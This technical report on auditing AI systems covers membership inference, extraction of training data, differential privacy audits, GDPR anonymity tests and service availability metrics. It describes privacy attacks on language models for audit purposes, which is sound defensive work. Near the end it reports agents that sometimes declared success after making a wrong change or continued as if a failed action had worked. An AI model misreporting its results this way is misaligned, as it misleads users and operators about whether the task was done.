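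CheckMIABench avoids these problems by using a copy of the model saved partway through training. Developers usually shuffle the training data, so the texts used before and after that point are random samples of the same material. For each model in Pythia, a family of open language models, Wang and colleagues used a copy saved near the end of the first pass through the data. They treated texts used before that point as members and later texts as non-members. They checked the split with four blind attacks, whose AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected from guessing.

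The method requires the training data, their order and intermediate copies of the model, which many developers do not publish. A provider that cooperates with an audit can take a simpler approach by removing duplicates from the whole data pool before training and then setting aside a random sample as non-members. In either case, the auditor should run a blind attack. If that attack does clearly better than guessing, the membership results are unreliable.

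### How few false positives decide the result

At an FPR of 0.1%, the result depends on a few non-members. Ilić and colleagues used 10,000 non-members, so the cut-off allowed only ten false positives. With only 1,000, a single record would determine the cut-off. EZ-MIA's TPR at this level was 14.0%, against 1.8% for the earlier method. The 95% Wilson interval for ten false positives in 10,000 runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If 1% of candidates were members, between 43% and 72% of the records EZ-MIA flagged as members would actually be members, depending on where in that range the true FPR lies.

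Still lower false positive rates can make an attack's precision look perfect. Jebreel and colleagues tested LiRA at an FPR of 0.001%, which allows less than one false positive among the roughly 30,000 non-members in their CIFAR-10 test. When they set the cut-off using the real model's records, no non-member scored above it, so precision appeared to be 100%.

An outside attacker does not have the list of training records, so they have to set the cut-off using shadow models. When Jebreel and colleagues did this for a classifier trained with standard measures against overfitting, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate. Precision fell to an average of 91% when 10% of candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. Auditors should therefore report the intended FPR, the number of false positives and how they chose the cut-off.

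The flagged records can also change from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues cite a comparison of six attacks at 0.1% FPR in which, for most attacks, fewer than 40% of the records flagged by either of two runs were flagged by both. A provider therefore cannot fix the problem by removing only the records one test flagged. Rankings of records by their likelihood ratios were more stable, although the very top still changed.

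### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

Membership inference usually works much better on a fine-tuned language model than on a pretrained one. Pretraining builds a model from scratch on a huge collection of text and may use each text only once, so any one text has little effect on the model. Fine-tuning uses a smaller dataset and often repeats it several times.

Wang and colleagues tested six known attacks on the clean Pythia split, against models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and no attack did significantly better than guessing. But with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the test could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

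In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found more leakage with a stronger attack. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion weights to run LiRA with 128 shadow models. Under typical training conditions, with one pass through the data, LiRA did better than guessing at every size, but its highest AUC was only 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. For the largest model, it was 0.553.

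Repeating training data increased leakage. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts seen late in training also tended to be easier to identify than earlier ones. In one test, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores were members. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability, so verbatim reproduction is a separate risk that needs its own test.

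The fine-tuning method also affects how well membership inference works. Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. On the same news articles, switching to LoRA reduced EZ-MIA's TPR at 1% FPR from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2 and from 99.0% to 17.6% for the larger Llama 2.

Jebreel and colleagues found that measures against overfitting cut the LiRA attack's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 image classifiers from 10.3% to 2.7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When they also started from a pretrained model, it fell to 0.5%. The improvement in privacy did not reduce accuracy on new images, which rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

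Results on commercial models are harder to interpret. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, attacked three models that return only text. They prompted each model many times for the next word of a passage to estimate the probability of the real word. They repeated this with known members and then known non-members placed before the passage, and measured how the probabilities changed.

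| Model | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% |

These rates are surprisingly high for pretrained models, but the test was small. It had 120 members and 120 non-members, and Niu and colleagues set aside seven of each as examples. An FPR of 5% among the remaining 113 non-members corresponds to five or six false positives. With five, the 95% interval for the FPR is about 2% to 10%.

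The benchmark, WikiMIA-25, also needs a blind check, one that ignores the model's outputs, before anyone can attribute the results to membership. The attacks that Niu and colleagues used for comparison all rely on those outputs, so they cannot rule out a difference in date or topic between the sets of members and non-members. The added examples might make such a difference easier to detect, because they come from the same two sets as the passages. When Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven examples between the sets, the AUC on an open model fell from 0.85 to 0.49. One would expect this drop whether the method detects membership or some other difference between the sets. The results justify further testing, but they are weak evidence that outsiders can identify the training data of commercial models.

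### The most exposed records

Even the TPR at a low FPR is an average over records, so a low value can coexist with severe leakage for some of them. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr found in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) that an attack with an average TPR of 4% could have a TPR of 99.9% on a single record, both at an FPR of 0.1%. People with rare diseases or unusual histories may be much more exposed than average.

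To measure one record's exposure, the auditor has to train many models with the record and many without it, and count how often the attack is right. A false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to one false positive in 1,000 models trained without the record. Training that many models is possible for a small classifier, but takes far too much compute for a large language model.

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two common errors that can make measured vulnerability too high. One is using a single cut-off for all records. A cut-off with an overall false positive rate (FPR) of 1% might have an FPR of 3% for some records and almost zero for others. In the paper's experiments, this led to an overestimate of the average true positive rate. The remedy is to rescale each record's scores using the average and standard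 deviation of its scores from shadow models trained without that record, so that the same cut-off gives each record about the same FPR.

The other error comes from drawing all the shadow models' training data from one limited pool. If each model uses half the pool, their datasets overlap heavily, and the models vary less than they would with independent data. In the simplest case, the measured variance is half the true variance, so the gap between the two bell curves, relative to their width, looks about 1.4 times its true size. A true AUC of 0.84 would then appear as 0.92. Jälkö and colleagues recommend correcting for this in every test that uses shadow models.

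When an auditor tests thousands of records, some will look highly exposed by chance. The auditor should therefore retest the records that look most exposed on newly trained models and report the second result.

### What to report

The table shows an entry for an invented hospital classifier that predicts which patients will be readmitted.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Readmission classifier, version 2.1, trained from scratch |
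| What membership reveals | Treatment at the hospital's addiction clinic |
| Test records | 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, split at random before training, after removal of duplicates |
| Blind attack | AUC 0.50, no sign of a difference between the sets |
| Attacker's access | Predicted probabilities, plus similar records for training shadow models |
| Attacks | Loss threshold and LiRA with 256 shadow models, corrected for the limited pool |
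| Cut-off | Set on the test's own non-members |
| Best result | TPR 3.0% (95% interval 2.7% to 3.4%) at 0.1% FPR, with 10 false positives |
| Precision | 23% if 1% of candidates are members, 77% if 10% are |
| Most exposed records | Top 20, retested on 2,000 new models; highest TPR 71% (68% to 74%) at 1% FPR |
| Date of the test | October 2026 |

The interval for the TPR treats the cut-off as fixed, so it does not include the uncertainty from having only ten false positives. For a language model, the entry should also state whether the test records came from pretraining or fine-tuning, which fine-tuning method the developers used, and how many times they repeated the data.

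An auditor could use this entry to reject a claim that no attacker can identify more than 1% of the patients at an FPR of 0.1%. A claim that no attacker can identify more than 5% would remain unproven, because a stronger attack might do better. The 71% result matters even if the average is acceptable, because the clinic owes its most unusual patient the same confidentiality as everyone else.

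## Data extraction rates and differential privacy bounds

In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the model to reproduce training data they may never have seen, such as a patient's phone number, whereas an attacker who infers membership usually has the record already. Tests can measure how often known extraction attacks succeed, while differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from one person's data.

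### Exact extraction

To test a language model for extraction, an auditor takes a record from its training data, often 100 tokens long, and splits it in half. The auditor gives the model the first half (the prefix) and checks whether it generates the second half (the suffix). The exact extraction rate is the share of tested records for which the model reproduces every token of the suffix.

The extraction rate does not measure how sensitive the extracted records are or how often they appeared in the training data. A model that reproduces a software licence found on thousands of web pages reveals little, but reproducing a phone number that appeared once in its training data is a serious risk. GovTech Singapore therefore also recommends a score for k-eidetic memorisation. A text is k-eidetically memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears at most k times in the training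 data, so a lower k is more worrying. To find k, the auditor has to search the training data, and a search for exact copies will miss copies of a phone number that are spaced differently.

Exact matching can understate leakage, because a continuation that gets one word wrong counts as a failure even if it reveals a diagnosis. The test can also overstate the risk, since a real attacker may not know the 50 tokens that come before the secret.

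### Repeated attempts

Most published extraction rates come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Many products instead pick at random among the likelier tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore multiply the probabilities of the suffix's tokens to get q, the probability that one attempt produces the whole suffix. For unfamiliar text, q is tiny. Even if each of 50 tokens had a probability of 90%, q would be only 0.5%.

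A record is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts have a probability of at least p of producing the suffix at least once:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q).

In one example, greedy decoding failed to reproduce the suffix because the correct 37th token was only the model's second choice. With random sampling, the probability q of generating the suffix in one attempt was 16.2%, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average, and 14 for a 90% chance of success. An auditor with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate q without sampling, by running the model once over the known record.

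Hayes and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the models' training data. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the extraction rate was 1.3% with greedy decoding, but 9.04% if the attacker could make as many attempts as necessary. For the model with 12 billion weights, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from a Pythia model than from GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, but GPT-Neo leaked more when the attacker made random attempts, regardless of how many.

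With enough attempts, a model may produce a text by chance rather than from memory. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the 2.8-billion-weight model on emails that were not in its training data. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of being extracted, compared with 0.3% of the others. Most of the extracted training emails were therefore memorised, not produced by chance.

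Hayes and colleagues do not prescribe values for n and p, because the right choice depends on the data. Attackers can often check a phone number or card number by other means, so a success on the fiftieth attempt may be as useful to them as one on the first. But if the service limits each user to ten attempts, the greedy rate may overstate the risk. For the 2.8-billion-weight model, the share of emails with an even chance of extraction approached the greedy rate of 1.3% only after more than 17 attempts.

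*PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes an auditing toolkit that includes this measure, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that do not have to generate text from left to right.

### Books in open-weight models

A model with a low average extraction rate can still have memorised entire works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would generate the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. They counted a suffix as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

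Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. Yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books is covered by suffixes with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
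| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

These shares are for short passages, each prompted with its own prefix from the book. Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words.

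Books published after the Llama models were trained served as a check for false positives. In one such novel, every suffix had a probability below 10⁻¹³%, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. A second test used Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only widely copied passages, such as Bible verses and part of a speech by Barack Obama. A match is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised a text, but does not show which copy it learned from. For example, a phone number in a model's output might come from a public website instead of the provider's customer files.

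Cooper and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound. Longer prefixes revealed more memorised text. Their later work found that one deterministic attempt can often produce a nearly exact copy of a passage that the model has only about a 0.1% chance of reproducing exactly. The results do not represent Books3 as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the 200 books, including many popular ones.

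An average extraction rate can hide extensive memorisation of a patient's record, as it can for a famous novel, even though the record is much less likely to appear many times in training data. An average of 0.6% could mean that a model has memorised a few words about many people or nearly everything about a few. A provider should therefore also report the highest extraction rate for any one person.

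### Planted records

Developers can also test memorisation by planting unique records, called canaries, in the training data, such as "The locker code is 481 902 337". Carlini and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that ranks all possible codes by the probability the model assigns them. There are a billion nine-digit codes. If the real one ranks 1,000th, an attacker who tries codes in that order needs 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of about 500 million without the model. The test can therefore detect leakage even if the model never produces the code by itself.

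Canaries give the tester control over how often each record appears, and they put no real person's data at risk. But their results may not apply to real records. A random number may be easier or harder to memorise than an ordinary sentence, and a canary planted once is weak evidence of the risk to a customer whose address appears in 40 emails. A filter that removes odd-looking text might also delete the canaries before training. Since the developer has to plant them in advance, an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use this test.

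### The differential privacy guarantee

Extraction tests and canaries measure what particular attacks achieve. Differential privacy gives a limit that applies to every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training process that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

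Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the person's data has no effect on these probabilities.

The usual method for training with differential privacy, DP-SGD, draws random batches of examples, limits how much each example can change the model's weights, and adds random noise to every update. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

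The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Suppose D contains a certain patient and D′ does not. Let S be the set of trained models for which an attacker would answer "member". The probability of S is the attacker's TPR if the provider trained on D and the FPR if the provider trained on D′. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

At an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ, an ε of 1 limits the TPR to 0.27% and an ε of 3 limits it to about 2%. At ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because the TPR can't exceed 100%. Swapping D and D′ and applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. The table uses whichever inequality gives the lower limit. The last column shows how confident an attacker could become that someone is a member, starting from a 1% suspicion.

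| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

These are worst cases. A model with an ε of 8 may leak very little in practice, but the guarantee does not prove it.

NIST published SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues), in 2025. The 2023 draft by Near and Darais describes an ε of 1 or less as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values of up to 20, but according to the draft, values near the top of this range do not always protect people meaningfully.

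The ε values of separate analyses of the same data add up. If a hospital trains a new model on the same patients every month with an ε of 1, the combined guarantee for the twelve models trained in a year is an ε of 12.

Differential privacy does not prevent conclusions that an attacker could reach without a person's data. If a model learns from patient records that smoking causes lung disease, an insurer can apply this to any smoker, whether or not that person was in the training data. NIST gives the example of a software vendor that guarantees nobody can ever re-identify a person in its database. Differential privacy does not justify this guarantee, because it only limits how much a release can help with re-identification.

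### Auditing a claimed ε

A mistake in the training software, such as failing to limit one example's influence, can invalidate the guarantee. An auditor can test a claimed ε by rearranging the first inequality:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) ÷ FPR ).

If an attack has a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(50), or 3.9. This estimate does not allow for sampling error. Suppose the attack flagged 500 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members. Using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the TPR (4.6%) and the upper end for the FPR (0.18%), the auditor can only conclude that ε is at least 3.2. That bound would refute a claim that ε is 3, but not a claim that it is 3.5.

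The calculation treats the 20,000 results as independent, which they would not be if they all came from one trained model. The traditional audit therefore trains many models with and without one record, as in tests of a single record's exposure, and each model provides one observation. The number of models limits the lower bound on ε that the auditor can prove. If 1,000 models trained without the record produce no false positives, the rule of three puts the FPR below about 0.3%. Even a TPR of 100% would prove only that ε is at least 5.8. Proving that ε is at least 8 would take about 9,000 models trained without the record.

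Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to obtain many observations from one model:

1. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The provider trains one model on the ordinary data and the included canaries.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score, such as a high score for a low loss.
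4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

Each canary has a 50% chance of being included in the training data. If the model is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the auditor's guess about whether a canary was included has at most an e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) chance of being correct, which is 73% for ε = 1. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor can compare the total number of correct guesses with the total from independent guesses at this rate, even though all the canaries influence the same model.

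Suppose the auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 180 right. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 85%, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.7. The auditor can reject a claim that ε is 1 but not a claim that it is 2. Even 200 correct guesses out of 200 would show only that ε is at least about 4, so a one-run audit also needs many guesses to test a large ε.

Later researchers have tried to get more information from each run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 variant in which the auditor groups the canaries, includes one from each group, and guesses which it was. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) addresses the design of the canaries and explains that auditors can get a tighter bound by first estimating the parameter of a related guarantee, Gaussian differential privacy. The method in *Privacy Audit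 as Bits Transmission* (2025) needs fewer observations and detected privacy violations in deliberately flawed software.

An auditor with white-box access can see every update during training and insert specially designed ones, while an auditor with black-box access can only add training examples and examine the final model. *UniAud* (2025) warns that black-box one-run audits give much looser results and may understate the real risk.

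An audit gives a lower bound on ε, and the mathematical proof gives an upper bound if the software correctly implements the algorithm. If a provider claims an ε of 8 and the audit finds that ε is at least 1.7, the audit is consistent with the claim but does not confirm it. The true value could be anywhere from 1.7 to 8, or above 8 if the software has an error that the audit missed.

### Why equal values of ε may not be comparable

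Two models with the same ε can protect people very differently, because the guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Near and Darais call this the unit of privacy and consider it more important in many ways than ε. In their example of taxi records, a guarantee for each trip hides whether a particular journey took place, but an attacker may still work out where a regular passenger lives. A guarantee for each passenger covers all of that person's trips.

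Likewise, if a hospital's ε of 1 applies to each medical note, a patient with ten notes has a guarantee of only ε = 10. The hospital could give every patient an ε of 1 by limiting how many notes it uses from each and adding more noise, but the model would probably be less accurate.

Some forms of differential privacy use other parameters, which analysts convert to ε and δ for comparison, and the resulting ε depends on the δ they choose. In the NIST draft, the same guarantee converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰, so a provider could make its ε look better by choosing a larger δ. The draft recommends a δ of 10⁻⁵ for most conversions and advises organisations to report the original parameters so that others can repeat the calculation.

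A large δ can also permit serious failures. A program that published each person's full record with probability 10⁻⁵ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In a dataset of a million people, it would expose about ten. δ should therefore be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

Finally, the guarantee may cover only part of the training. Companies often fine-tune an existing language model with differential privacy, which does not protect the data used to pretrain it. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, Google, 2025) warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. The team used differential privacy throughout the training of VaultGemma, an open model with one billion weights.

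Google gives VaultGemma's guarantee as an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. For one sequence, this limits the TPR to 0.74% at an FPR of 0.1%. But if someone's address appears in five sequences, the guarantee for that person weakens to an ε of 10, which allows almost any TPR.

Differential privacy probably also made VaultGemma less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports factuality scores, which estimate the share of a model's factual statements that are correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and the similar-sized Gemma 3 scored 51.9%. On science topics, the scores were 39.5% and 50.4%. VaultGemma used data from the older Gemma 2 series, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

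### Anonymity under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a provider has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, set out a test for such claims. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

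- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, intentionally or not.

The authority has to consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. It may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. It should also consider direct access to the model. A filter that removes phone numbers from a chatbot's answers therefore reduces the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, but not necessarily the likelihood of extracting it directly from the model.

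The EDPB does not give a numerical threshold for "insignificant". It asks authorities to look for metrics on the likelihood of re-identification and for reports on who tested the model, when and how. No single element is decisive, and a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the tester tried.

Extraction rates are therefore more useful for disproving anonymity than for proving it. Because the test applies to every person, an auditor who extracts one patient's details by reasonable means has strong evidence against a claim of anonymity, even if the average rate is tiny. If the auditor instead tests a random 10,000 of a million patients and extracts nothing, then by the rule of three the same attack could still succeed against up to about 300 of the million, and a stronger attack might expose more.

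An exact extraction rate is also narrower than the legal test. The EDPB notes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate. If a model states the wrong diagnosis for a real patient, an exact-match test counts the output as a failed extraction, even though the output is still about that patient.

Differential privacy fits the legal test better, because its limit applies to every person and every attack. A small ε for each person, covering all the training data, would be strong evidence of anonymity if the software implements it correctly. A guarantee for each document is weaker evidence. A model could satisfy it and still learn a politician's date of birth from thousands of articles, since no single article has much effect on the model. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that authorities should examine but does not specify an ε, a δ or a unit of privacy.

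The provider has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the provider took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the provider breached its GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance. An auditor's conclusion that anonymity is unproven may therefore be a legal problem for the provider.

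## Availability and consistency of service

Reliability indicators describe how a system performs in ordinary use, whereas most robustness and privacy indicators describe what an attacker can do to it. The oldest reliability indicator is availability, the share of time, or of requests, in which a service responds as specified.

### Availability by time and by requests

Engineers compute time-based availability from two averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long the service runs before it fails, and the mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then takes to restore:

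availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR).

A service that runs for 999 hours and then takes an hour to repair has an availability of 99.9%, and so does one that runs for 999 minutes and takes a minute to repair. An hour's outage every six weeks could disrupt a whole shift at a call centre where a minute's outage every 17 hours has little effect. An auditor therefore needs the average running time between failures and the average repair time as well as the availability. *Define success criteria*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI from the Digital Transformation Agency, lists availability, mean time between failures (MTBF) and response time as separate reliability metrics and warns that relying on a single metric could create false confidence.

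Request-based availability is the number of successful requests divided by total requests. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, says Google prefers this measure to uptime because a service spread across the world is almost always working somewhere, so its uptime means little. With 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99%, such a service can fail up to 250 requests a day and still meet the target.

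The two measures can give very different results for the same outage. Suppose a chatbot receives an average of 100 requests a minute over 30 days and is completely down for one hour.

| When the outage happens | Requests per minute | Failed requests | Availability by time | Availability by requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 10 | 600 | 99.86% | 99.99% |
| An average hour | 100 | 6,000 | 99.86% | 99.86% |
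| The busiest hour | 400 | 24,000 | 99.86% | 99.44% |

Partial outages widen the gap between availability measured by requests and availability measured by time. If a third of requests fail during three hours of average traffic, availability by requests is again 99.86%. Availability by time is 99.58% if the provider counts partial failure as downtime and 100% otherwise.

A request that never reaches the provider's servers does not appear in their logs, so a network failure can look like a period of low traffic in request counts. Test requests sent from outside the provider's network can reveal such failures.

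### Error budgets and components in series

O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* defines the error budget as one minus the availability target, which is the amount of failure the target permits. Over 30 days (43,200 minutes), a 99.9% target leaves a budget of 43.2 minutes and a 99.99% target leaves 4.3 minutes. Development teams can use the budget for risky launches as long as they do not exceed it, and many set alerts for when it shrinks too fast.

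An error budget counts all failures equally, although some are much worse than others. Google compares a contacts application that fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during repairs. An auditor should not therefore assume that more downtime always means worse management.

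Most AI services also depend on several components, such as a login system, a document store, a search index, a payment service and another company's model. If a request needs all five, and each is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, the service is available 0.999⁵, or 99.5%, of the time. That allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in 30 days, compared with 43 minutes for a single component. An accurate figure for the model alone can therefore overstate the availability customers get.

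Backups, by contrast, raise availability. If either of two models can handle a request and each is available 99% of the time, both will be down only 0.01% of the time, again assuming independent failures. That assumption is hard to verify. After an outage in 2026, many reports blamed a Microsoft data centre region from which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all draw computing power. Notebookcheck found no documentation of that link, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a cause, so a customer who had paid for two providers could not tell whether they shared a point of failure.

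### What published uptime records leave out

AI providers publish availability figures on their status pages. The table converts three of them into downtime per 30 days. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's page, and the Claude figure is Anthropic's, as cited in Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026).

| Service | Period | Reported availability | Equivalent downtime in 30 days |
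|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 39 minutes |
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | about 99.05% | 6.8 hours |

Claude's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, was unavailable more than nine times as much as a 99.9% availability target would allow. Uptime Institute calls its availability substandard for enterprise services.

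The records are less comparable than they look. OpenAI combines all subscription tiers, models and error types in its figures, and notes that an individual customer's availability may differ. Its API figure covers 12 components. If a status page averaged 12 components equally, a ten-hour outage of the only one a customer needed would appear as 50 minutes of downtime.

Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* points out that providers also decide which problems to post and how severe to call them. These choices can have a large effect on reported uptime. Anthropic's figure of 99.05% amounts to about 20 hours of disruption in 90 days. For February 2026, which falls within that period, IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* counted 55 Anthropic incidents lasting 282 hours in total, and 23 OpenAI incidents lasting 80 hours. Many incidents only raised the error rate of one model,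 and some may have overlapped, so incident time is not the same as downtime. But a customer who relied on an affected model may have had a much worse month than the 99.05% figure suggests.

Status pages do not show every loss of service. When the Argentine firm Belo lost its access to Claude, the models were presumably still working for everyone else.

A service-level agreement, the contract that sets an availability target and the penalty for missing it, can have exclusions. Google describes an external target of 99.9% per quarter for its paid office software, with penalties in the contract and a stricter internal target. It also describes an advertising system whose scheduled maintenance counted as planned downtime and so did not reduce its measured availability. Before comparing a provider's record with its commitment, an auditor should check that both use the same definition of downtime,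 period and exclusions.

### Delivered answers and valid answers

A language model often fails by promptly returning a fluent wrong answer, without the error code that a conventional web service usually returns when it fails. Monitoring software that counts error codes misses these failures, so a service can have 100% availability even if all its answers are wrong.

The remedy is to change what counts as success. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends indicators that divide good events by all events, and "good" can include a condition on quality. One of its examples is the share of stock checks that used data less than ten minutes old. For an AI service, the equivalent is

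valid-answer rate = valid answers delivered on time ÷ all requests.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests and delivers 99,900 answers on time. Reviewers grade a random sample of 1,000 answers and find 940 valid. The estimated valid-answer rate is 0.999 × 0.94, or 93.9%, with a 95% interval of about 92.3% to 95.2%. About 6,000 requests received an invalid answer and only 100 received no answer on time, so raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly improve the service.

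The provider has to define "valid" before grading starts. If a language model does the grading, the auditor also needs the model's error rates, as with the automated judges of jailbreaks.

An agent's final message is a particularly poor guide to whether its task succeeded. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the database after each run. Many failed runs ended normally after valid actions, so a monitor that looked only for error messages would have missed them. Averaged across models, about 10% of failures involved a completed but wrong change, such as an update to the wrong record, and the agent sometimes reported success. Another 80% involved tool errors or unsuccessful lookups from which the agent did not recover, and some agents continued as if the action had worked.

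### Success every time

A valid-answer rate is an average, so it does not show whether the same request would succeed again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate runs, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k, which has the same form as ASR@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

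The right metric depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. If a programmer can run automatic tests on ten versions of a program and keep one that works, pass@10 is a fair measure. Pass^k is more relevant to a customer service system that issues refunds, because a customer whose refund goes to the wrong account cannot discard that attempt.

Suppose one agent always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task 90% of the time.

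| | Always solves 90% of tasks | Solves every task 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 90% | almost 100% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |

The operator of the agent with fixed failures can identify the tasks it fails and send them to a person. The other agent could fail on any task. But pass^8 gives the chance of satisfying eight customers in a row only if they all bring the same task. If each brings a task drawn at random, that chance is 43% for both agents.

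To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for a task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, for which the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The formula is still correct on average, because such an agent will sometimes succeed nine or ten times out of ten, which gives estimates of 20% and 100%. For one task, though, an estimate that jumps from 2.2% to 100% with two more successes is almost useless. Auditors should look for many tasks and for more runs than k.

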